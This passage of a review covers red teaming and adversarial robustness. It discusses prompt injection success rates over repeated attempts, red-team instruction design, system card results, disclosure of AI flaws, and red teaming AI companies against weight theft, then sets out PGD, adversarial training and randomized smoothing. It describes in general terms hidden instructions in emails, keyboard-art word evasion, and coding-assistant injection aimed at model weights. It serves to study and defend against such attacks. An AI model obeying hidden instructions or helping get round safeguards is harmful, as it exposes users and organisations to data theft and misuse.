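Real attempts are rarely independent in this way, and an average can hide large differences between goals. If attempts at one of 100 goals always succeed and attempts at the other 99 never do, the average success rate for a single attempt is again 1 percent, but after 100 attempts at every goal, the share of goals achieved is still 1 percent. A test with one attempt per goal cannot distinguish this system from one where every goal has a 1 percent chance, although an attacker who keeps trying would find the second far easier to break.

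Published figures for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results of a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injection attacks. The right-hand column shows what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction if attempts were independent |
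|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for 10 attempts and badly wrong for 100, most likely because some attacks almost always fail while others succeed quite easily, so the later attempts are mostly on the difficult cases. The measured 63 percent matches the earlier example only by coincidence, because that example started from 1 percent. An attacker who learns from each failure could also do better than the formula predicts.

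The number of attempts to test should depend on how many a real attacker would get. Anyone can send the company's assistant a hundred emails, but for a service that suspends accounts after three suspicious requests, the success rate for three attempts matters more.

### How the instructions change the findings

Different instructions can produce different results even when the attacker, target and judge stay the same. Feffer and colleagues tested this in the second part of their 2026 paper. They had a language model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises for human red teamers to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy. Each version described the harm at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version gave only that category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the most detailed specified instructions for making a particular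 poison.

The researchers combined five templates, three harms and three levels of detail to make 45 sets of instructions. One attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them in an automated loop. The researchers used these against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced a usable response. A single judge model scored each response out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

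| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / at the middle level / in detail | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without definitions of harm / with definitions | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The effect of more specific instructions depended on the type of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6 to 12.5 percent as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it was highest, at 22.7 percent, with the most specific instructions. Against the largest target model, GLM-5.2, 13.9 percent of attacks based on the broad instructions for physical harm succeeded, but only 5.3 percent of those based on the most detailed ones did. Feffer and colleagues think an explicit request for something very dangerous triggers a refusal that a vaguer request can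 avoid.

They also estimated that the choice of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and the choice of target model by about 1.31. Someone comparing two published tests of different models could therefore mistake a difference in the tests' instructions for a difference in the models' safety.

Some of these results are firmer than others. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, so they can attribute differences in the results to them. They did not assign length, examples or definitions this way. Whether a set of instructions had examples depended on which of the five templates it came from, so that comparison rests on five documents, even though there were 20,812 responses. Some other feature of the templates might explain the difference.

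The success rates also combine harms of very different severity. An attacker told to look for physical harm in general can succeed by eliciting something mild, which is easier than obtaining a recipe for poison. By Chouldechova and colleagues' standard, the broad and detailed versions therefore measure different things. The red teamers in the experiment were AI models, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. The main patterns did hold when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced model, first as attacker and then as target.

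Feffer and colleagues want red teams to publish, or at least describe, the instructions they give participants. They also warn that an exercise cannot show that a model is free of harms participants were never asked to look for. This advice doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

### Success rates in recent system cards

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave prompt injection results by product setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The results differed so much between settings that one setting's result did not show how vulnerable the model was in another. According to VentureBeat, attacks in a restricted coding environment failed on all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without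 extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

Later models have done much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. No attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read.

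The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is fairly informative because both rates come from the same test with the same number of attempts. Opus 4.5's rate of 33.6 percent after 10 attempts comes from a different test, and the attacks in the two tests may have differed in strength, so the gap between 33.6 and 2.0 percent does not show that models became 17 times safer.

The perfect browser result also does not rule out failures. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations the model will encounter, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3 percent would pass all of them about one time in twenty. Attackers can also choose their targets. If the 2.0 percent from Gray Swan's test carried over to real mail assistants, a criminal who sent 15 messages to each of 1,000 companies could expect to succeed at about 20 of them.

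## Whether the two kinds of red teaming are one practice

Cyber red teams and AI red teams publish largely separate research. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 review by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. The review recorded which stages of an engagement each paper mentioned. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and no cyber paper did. No AI paper mentioned scanning, vulnerability analysis, breaking into ordinary software, or the pre-engagement stage, when a team and its client agree on scope and rules.

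The review is good evidence that the two groups write about different things, but weaker evidence about how they work. All 99 AI red teaming papers attacked a model, but reviewers would probably classify a paper as AI red teaming because it did so. A researcher who tests a public chatbot from a personal account has no client, so there is no pre-engagement stage to report. Firms that break into clients' networks often have to keep their findings confidential, and some may have attacked AI systems without publishing anything about it. Microsoft's AI red team does both kinds of work. Microsoft calls it one of the first in the industry to do so, which suggests that the combination was uncommon. Counting papers also can't show whether the groups should merge, since they may do different jobs and publish separately for that reason.

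### Khlaaf's case for another name

Khlaaf thinks the two practices are different and that AI developers have taken the wrong name for theirs. When Khlaaf wrote in 2023, AI developers used "red teaming" to mean asking a language model for harmful output and then adjusting the model, rather than testing an organisation's defenders. Khlaaf calls the developers' practice boundary testing or stress testing, an established way to check software with extreme or unusual inputs. It can reveal unknown ways of failing, but it doesn't measure how ready a system is to resist an attack. A company that hears its email assistant has been through "red teaming" may think the test measured this readiness, and Khlaaf warns of a false sense of assurance.

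Testing the edges of a system's normal range is difficult if nobody has defined that range. Khlaaf therefore proposes borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm. For the email assistant, the domain might include summarising business letters in English and exclude giving medical advice. Developers would then assess the hazards within that domain. General-purpose models have no such domain, and Khlaaf thinks they have too many possible uses for anyone to assess all their risks at once.

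The best reply to Khlaaf is that some AI red teaming does test a defence. The LLMail-Inject contest, for example, measured how well a mail assistant's protections resisted attack. Part of the objection still holds, because no employee had to notice, investigate or stop the attacks.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the term "red teaming" but agrees with Khlaaf that AI red teaming is a form of testing. Its *AI Red Teaming* defines the practice as third-party safety and security evaluation, and places it among the testing and evaluation methods that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades. It advises AI evaluators not to reinvent those methods.

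### AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming

Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Their main reason is that attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is a model. An attacker could use a stolen password to open a company's whole mail server, or hide an instruction in an email that the company's email assistant reads. A team that tests only the server or only the assistant could miss one of these attacks, so it would fail to emulate a real attacker, who could try both.

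Testing the parts separately can also give the wrong answer about the whole. Sinha and colleagues point out that secure components can be vulnerable in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure ones. Suppose the assistant obeys hidden instructions one time in ten, but cannot open the payroll file or send email outside the company. Testing the model alone would reveal a serious weakness, while testing the whole system would show that an outsider still could not use it to get the payroll file.

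Under this proposal, AI red teams would adopt rules of engagement, legal protection for testers who act in good faith, and attacker profiles based on real threat intelligence. Sinha and colleagues repeat the complaint that jailbreak researchers often pursue small gains in attack success rate without asking whether an attacker could find the same material through a web search. Cyber red teams would learn how to attack models and bring in psychologists or chemists when an exercise covered psychological harm or weapons. Sinha and colleagues note that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud computing and networked household devices.

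Opponents of the merger reply that software and AI differ in kind, and that rules from security would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that the vulnerabilities don't differ in kind even if the systems do, because an attacker takes the easiest route through either kind of system. This is a good answer for harms that involve an attacker, but it doesn't cover a chatbot's cruel reply to a person in distress, or a summary that leaves out a safety warning. Sinha and colleagues include psychological harm among the risks of AI, but they also call adversary emulation the defining feature of red teaming, and these cases involve no adversary to emulate.

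The literature review is also not independent support for the merger, because six of the seven people who wrote it also wrote the paper that proposes merging.

### Separate institutions for AI flaws

Much of the argument for treating the two kinds of red teaming separately concerns what happens after someone finds a flaw. With ordinary software, the finder usually follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately, sometimes through a coordinator such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon, and waiting for a fix before publishing. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning or update refers to.

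*Building Trust* (2024) gives two reasons why this system fits AI badly. First, some flaws are statistical. If a tester suspects that the email assistant treats complaints from women as less urgent, one misjudged email proves very little, so the tester would have to compare many similar emails. Second, bias may not meet the accepted definition of a security vulnerability. The paper proposes a neutral body that would decide whether a reported problem is a safety hazard and give it a CFE (Common Flaws and Exposures) number.

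People can also disagree about whether a model's behaviour is a flaw, since that depends partly on what the model is for. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes that developers state a model's purpose and scope in an extended model card, a document that accompanies the model. According to the paper, reporters and developers would probably resolve most cases themselves, and a panel of outside experts would settle the remaining disputes.

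Evidence suggests that current systems for reporting AI flaws work poorly. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 of them and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI had separate channels for vulnerabilities and harmful content, so people had to decide which kind of problem they had found before reporting it. Developers said they needed to know a model's version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

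Longpre and colleagues built a single form that accepts every kind of flaw, whether or not it involves an attacker, and can send one report to several organisations. They developed it with CERT and MITRE, which publishes the ATT&CK catalogue. Their project supports part of each position, because AI flaws needed broader categories than security forms usually offer, but existing security institutions could help handle them. Comparing forms cannot show whether a separate institution would get flaws repaired faster.

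### Flaws that nobody can patch

Another argument for treating AI separately is that many of its flaws have no known fix. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. When a slightly altered picture fools an image classifier, there is usually no faulty line to change, because the error comes from the combined effect of the model's parameters. The developer can train the model on that picture, but another altered picture may fool it. Sinha and colleagues say that researchers have studied such adversarial examples for over a decade but have made little progress on robustness.

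Security engineers also face flaws they can't patch. Spectre is a class of attacks on modern processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early. A wrong prediction can leave traces that reveal secret data, and manufacturers can't remove the prediction without making processors much slower. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share information about which internet addresses they can reach. A network can announce addresses that belong to someone else and so receive the owner's traffic. Engineers know how to design a safer protocol, but too much of the internet depends on BGP for them to replace it.

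With both Spectre and BGP, engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out and add further layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. The comparison is limited because engineers understand why Spectre and BGP are insecure but often can't explain why a model made a particular mistake. Still, it shows that the lack of a patch is not enough reason to exclude AI flaws from cybersecurity. A better reason to treat them separately is that people disagree about what counts as a flaw. Nobody disputes that Spectre leaks secrets, but a tester and a developer can examine the same chatbot answer and disagree about whether it is biased.

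Unpatchable flaws still make disclosure harder. Someone who finds an ordinary flaw keeps quiet for a limited time because a fix is coming. If no fix is coming, publishing the flaw can give attackers a method that works for years, while silence leaves users unaware of the risk. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer delays before publication and coordination among more organisations. They also recommend recording the general weakness separately from each specific attack, as security engineers already do for software. Prompt injection would be a general weakness, and the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot would be one instance of it. Microsoft could fix that instance even though nobody has eliminated prompt injection.

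Coordination matters more when one attack works on many models. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports don't share them by default, so whoever finds a flaw has to notify every affected developer. In a case described by Sinha and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which patched the problem, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Models that anyone can download are even harder to protect, because the developer cannot recall or update copies people already have.

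Repair then mostly means limiting the damage. The company can't make its email assistant immune to hidden instructions, but it can require an employee's approval before the assistant sends anything outside the company. Whether this works depends on the assistant, the approval step and the employee together, so the argument for testing whole systems is strong here.

### "Security theater" and the social critics

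Other critics are more concerned with how companies use AI red teaming than with which field it belongs to. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

They examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half published specific examples of what the testers had found, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. Developers' public responses to outside research were also mostly muted. The response to the report from Nasr and colleagues was a rare exception, but OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after the researchers published their findings,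 which they did 90 days after telling the company.

No test stopped a release, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Feffer and colleagues found their cases through public reports and news stories, and a company that quietly abandoned a model might never have publicised the test. Developers may also have fixed the most serious problems before release. The stronger part of their criticism is that they found no standard for AI comparable to the repair plan that a European bank must submit after its test. They still see value in red teaming, which in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They propose that testers say in advance how much risk is acceptable, and say afterwards who must make the repairs.

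Interviews with practitioners suggest why red teams miss some problems. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or evaluate collections of adversarial prompts, and concludes that their ideas of risk led them to overlook who uses a model, in what setting and through what kind of conversation. For example, a collection of single English prompts will not reveal a problem that develops over a long conversation in another language. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China and found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often stayed hidden until after release. They blame resistance and inertia within organisations, as well as a lack of research on users. Both studies can show that these problems exist, but their samples are too small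 to show how common they are.

Some critics want members of the public to take part in AI red teaming. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces public AI red teaming partly to the military and cybersecurity, and partly to hacking and content moderation, which drew ordinary users into testing companies' systems.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also want to widen what is tested. They would examine a system at seven stages, from the first proposal to its retirement, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. At the company with the email assistant, this could mean asking whether the assistant should ever be able to send replies. They agree with Sinha and colleagues that testers should look beyond the model and learn from cybersecurity, but they reject the idea that red teaming is strictly adversarial. A review like this could prevent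 problems that no later test would solve. But calling it red teaming makes the term even less precise, since a company could then say it had "red teamed" a product after a planning meeting.

### Red teaming an AI company

The ambiguity is greatest when someone proposes to red team an AI company. The testers might try to get its model to explain how to make a poison, or they might break into the company and try to steal the model's weights, the main part of its trained parameters. The second exercise is much closer to a bank's red team test, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for detailed specifications for it.

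Good results in the first exercise don't predict good results in the second. A model might refuse every request for a poison recipe, but someone who stole its weights could undo the training behind those refusals. Gekker and colleagues say that someone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards with relatively few additional training examples and keep its abilities. The thief would also obtain the product of research and computing that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

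Their July 2026 agenda distinguishes attackers by their resources. Level OC3 covers persistent attackers who don't work for a state, OC4 covers leading institutions with cyber capabilities, and OC5 covers the best-resourced states. Commercial red teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some at OC4, but Gekker and colleagues say none can fully imitate OC5. They propose compensating by giving testers advantages that a state might obtain for itself, such as an employee's credentials, access to buildings and detailed knowledge of the company's systems. These resemble the leg-ups in bank tests, except that they would be part of the plan, whereas bank testers receive them only when stuck.

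The specifications would also set how many expert testers an exercise needs, how long it lasts and which aggressive methods they may use, including malware and deceiving staff. Otherwise, a company could hire a small team, forbid the most promising attacks and announce that it had passed. The company would have to fix what the testers found by a deadline, perhaps two weeks for the most urgent problems, and then let them try again. This requirement would address one of Feffer and colleagues' main complaints about tests of models.

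The more than 20 experts who contributed to the agenda ranked these specifications second for cost-effectiveness, though not among the ten most important priorities. Three of the paper's authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, a firm that sells red teaming to AI companies. Irregular's researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop that produced the rankings. The paper discloses this, and the research organisation RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias, but readers still have reason to be cautious about the paper's claim that existing services are inadequate.

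Even a test aimed at theft needs people who understand AI. Gekker and colleagues want testers to examine the servers that run the model and the controls on its training data and saved copies, and to check whether an intruder could exploit the company's internal AI tools. A tester might hide instructions in a document that a coding assistant reads, then use the assistant's permissions to get closer to the weights. This attack would combine prompt injection with network intrusion, and none of the 69 cyber papers reported one like it.

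## Adversarial robustness in machine learning: error under the worst permitted change

A red team looks for particular inputs that make a system fail. Researchers who study adversarial robustness measure how often a model still answers correctly when an attacker may alter every input within a fixed limit. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one category from a list. Researchers usually test them on public collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet has larger pictures in a thousand categories.

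### Robust risk and robust accuracy

A classifier's ordinary error rate is the share of inputs that it labels wrongly. Robust risk is the error rate after an attacker has replaced each input with the worst permitted version of it. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, defines it in a way that amounts to

R(h) = E( max over z in U(x) of 1{h(z) ≠ y} ).

Here h is the model, x is an input such as a picture, and y is its correct label. The perturbation set U(x) contains every version of x that the attacker may submit, and z is one of those versions. The term 1{h(z) ≠ y} equals 1 if the model mislabels z and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 1 if the model mislabels even one permitted version. E is the average over random input-label pairs from the kind of data the model will work on.

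Robust accuracy is 1 − R(h). Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly, but for 30 of those 90 an attacker can find a permitted change that makes the model mislabel the picture. Its accuracy is 90 percent and its robust accuracy is 60 percent. If the attacker may change nothing, U(x) contains only x, and robust risk equals the ordinary error rate.

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker sees the finished model and each picture before choosing a change, and can choose a different change every time. An attacker who had to use the same change on every picture would have a harder task. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks of this kind, in which a single "universal" pattern causes errors when added to most images. A model could resist every universal pattern and still have low robust accuracy.

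Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how many dangerous changes, meaning permitted changes that fool the model, exist around a picture. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99 percent of the dangerous changes around every picture. Its robust accuracy is zero, the same as with no defence. To estimate how many dangerous changes remained around a picture, they confined an attack to a small part of the perturbation set and enlarged that part until the attack succeeded. Most of the defences that earlier attacks had broken had not reduced the number at all, so zero was a fair score for them. Among the best models, however, a higher robust accuracy often came from removing the last few dangerous changes around pictures that were already almost safe. The number of dangerous changes matters if an attacker gets only a few attempts, but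 an attacker who has a copy of the model can keep searching until they find one that remains.

### The usual perturbation sets

A colour picture stores the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The most common perturbation set limits the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single number. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker may change every number in the picture by up to 8 on the original scale.

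The other common set limits the total change, measured by the ℓ2 norm. This is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

These limits permit quite different attacks. Turning one black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 each, so the ℓ2 distance is the square root of 3, or about 1.73. Both limits forbid this change. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces almost the same ℓ2 distance, about 1.74. The ℓ∞ limit permits this faint change, although its ℓ2 distance is more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit.

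Researchers chose small changes because they normally don't affect the correct label. If a change to a picture of a cat is too small to see, a model that labels the new picture a truck has made an error, and no person has to check the picture to confirm it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that an exact limit makes a claim of robustness falsifiable, because anyone can disprove it by finding an input within the limit that the model gets wrong. According to Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, the norms are also easy to calculate, suit any task, and let an attack program quickly bring a picture that exceeds the limit back within it.

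Carlini and colleagues concede that these sets match real threats poorly, and security researchers have taken that criticism much further. Carlini and colleagues still defend the sets, arguing that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too. But a good score under tiny changes is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who can make large ones.

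The norms also match human perception poorly. Muthukumar and colleagues altered an ImageNet picture of a rose hip in four ways, each with a largest change of 240/255. After random noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, it was still recognisably a rose hip. The fourth change turned it into a picture of something else. A limit that permits the blur therefore also permits the fourth change, and a model can be "robust" to that change only by labelling the new picture wrongly. For this reason, they argue that a perfect score under these norms may be neither achievable nor desirable.

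Their alternative measures how far a change moves a picture towards training pictures with other labels. Blur gets a low score because it doesn't make a rose hip look more like any other category. Other researchers have used neural networks to judge how similar two pictures look to people, but attackers can fool those networks too.

### Finding a bad input by repeated gradient steps

An attacker who has the model's parameters can use the loss to find an input that the model gets wrong. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to increase it. The gradient of the loss shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to do this.

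The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every number by the full allowance in one step. This is quick, but the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the original picture, and the best direction may change along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, relied on a stronger version called projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

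next picture = Π( current picture + α · sign(∇L) ).

In this formula, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and "sign" keeps only its direction for each number, up or down. α is the size of each step, and Π moves any number beyond the limit back to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a number starts at 100, may change by at most 8, and moves by 2 at each step. After four upward steps it reaches 108. If the gradient still points upwards, the fifth step takes it to 110 and Π returns it to 108. A neighbouring number might rise for three steps and then fall because changes elsewhere in the picture have reversed its gradient.

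The loss has many peaks within the limit, so the result could depend heavily on where the attack starts. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures. The attack reached peaks that were far apart but had almost the same height. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks.

The choice of attack can still make a large difference to measured robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper on faster training, reports that a CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 51.31 percent under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43 percent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. AutoAttack found misclassified inputs that PGD had missed. Robust accuracy measured by attacking a model is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

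### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train the model on attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues wrote the task as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ).

The model's parameters are θ, the attacker's change is δ, and S is the set of permitted changes. L is the loss, which replaces the count of errors used in robust risk. The count gives no direction for improvement during training because it usually stays the same when the parameters change slightly. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change that produces the highest loss on the current model, and the developer solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that keep that loss low.

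In practice, the developer takes a small batch of training pictures, runs PGD on each against the current model, and adjusts the parameters to label the attacked pictures correctly. The developer then repeats this with the next batch and the updated model. This takes a lot of computation, because a ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to every adjustment.

If the developer could solve the inner problem exactly and reduce the loss almost to zero, no permitted change would defeat the model. PGD only approximates the solution, and approximations that take less computation can fail completely. In the 2025 experiments on faster training, a model trained with single-step FGSM attacks at 8/255 labelled 84.89 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, the best result among the four methods compared, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00 percent. It had learned to resist the single-step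 attack but not stronger ones.

In ordinary learning theory, if the class of models is suitable and there is enough data, a model that does well on the training examples will also do well on new ones. Montasser proved that this can fail for robust learning. For some problems, any method that picks a single model from the class will fail, even if it minimises robust risk on the training examples. A method that trains several models on different subsets of the data and takes a majority vote can succeed on the same problems. The result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that adversarial training fails on ordinary pictures.

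### Certification by randomised smoothing

A failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would also fail. By 2019, researchers had broken many defences that had looked strong against earlier attacks. Some researchers had turned to certificates, which are proofs that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer. Exact methods of certification check every change within the limit mathematically, but at the time they couldn't handle networks large enough for ImageNet.

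In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) improved a method that works for a network of any size. The method makes many copies of the input picture and adds random noise to every number in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier labels the noisy copies, and the "smoothed" classifier returns the most common label.

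Let p₁ be the probability that the ordinary classifier gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an ℓ2 distance below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels noisy copies of a picture "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Any attack within that distance leaves the answer as "cat".

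The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The share of "cat" labels falls fastest when a flat boundary separates the "cat" pictures from the "dog" pictures and the attacker moves straight toward it. Even then, the share would still be about 75 percent after a change of 0.3 and would reach 50 percent only at 0.64.

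Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1.73, so this certificate doesn't cover it. The smoothed classifier may well still label the picture "cat", but there is no proof that it must. With the same noise, covering that change would require the classifier to label about 99.97 percent of the noisy copies "cat". The certified radius of 0.64 does cover a change of 163 steps out of 255 to a single colour of a single pixel. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers less than half a step for each number.

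Nobody can calculate p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them from a sample of noisy copies and uses cautious bounds. If 900 of 1,000 copies are classified as "cat", the certified distance is slightly below 0.64. There is also a small chance, which the user sets in advance, that the certificate is wrong. Even a valid certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the certified distance, so a picture of a fox could be classified as "cat" throughout.

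Cohen and colleagues therefore reported certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the answer is both correct and certified at a given distance. These were their results on ImageNet:

| Noise (σ) | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified ℓ2 distance | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

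The smallest of these distances that covers the white pixel is 2.0, and at that distance the model had a correct, certified answer for fewer than one picture in five. Adding more noise allows answers to be certified at larger distances, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy falls. Vassilev and colleagues report that later researchers improved the results by using a second model to remove the noise before classification.

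Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound. If a model has a certified accuracy of 37 percent and the best known attack leaves it with 50 percent under the same limit, its robust accuracy is between 37 and 50 percent.

### Where the benchmarks stand

In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained had a robust accuracy of 46 percent under their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28 percent under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, and labelled 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. An attacker can therefore use changes that are hard to see to make that model mislabel about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

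Progress has slowed. Muthukumar and colleagues observed in 2025 that RobustBench scores had levelled off, and none of the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's 2026 comparison dates from after 2024. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes earlier experiments in which larger models and more data improved CIFAR-10 robustness, but only up to a plateau near 90 percent, partly because some attacked pictures also fooled people. On that evidence, the best current model is about 15 points below the practical ceiling, rather than the 25 points that separate it from a perfect score.

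Bunzel is mainly interested in how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be robust. Papers on robust models usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely say how accurate the same network would have been with normal training. A buyer who reads that a robust model is 84 percent accurate can't tell whether robust training lowered its accuracy by two points or ten. The table gives Bunzel's averages. The last column includes only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same kind of network.

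| Pictures and limit | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy lost compared with normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel also compares the robust models with the most accurate normal models of any kind, which widens the gap to between 7.7 and 29.5 points. That comparison exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the most accurate models also have better designs. It is still relevant to a company that could buy one of those models instead.

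Newer methods have not eliminated the loss of ordinary accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents an addition to adversarially trained networks that raised their robust accuracy in most tests but modestly lowered their ordinary accuracy.

Language models have no comparable score, mainly because researchers haven't agreed on a perturbation set for text. A pixel value can change by 1/255, but the smallest change to a sentence replaces a whole character or word, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning. A large change can also leave the meaning intact. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which a chatbot refuses a request containing a forbidden word but supplies the harmful information when the user draws that word with keyboard characters.

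Researchers therefore report attack success rates for language models. This rate resembles robust risk, but the maximum covers only the attacks that somebody tried, not every input within a defined limit, so SecAlign could look robust on older benchmarks and much weaker against the LLMail-Inject attacks. According to the 2025 paper on scaling, larger language models are more accurate but not consistently more robust.

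### Noise, faults and changed conditions

Engineers also call a system robust if it keeps working when conditions change and nobody is attacking it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) calls this non-adversarial robustness. Errors can come from noise in the data or from distribution shift, where the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. For example, a model trained on images from a hospital's old X-ray machine may make more mistakes on images from a new one.

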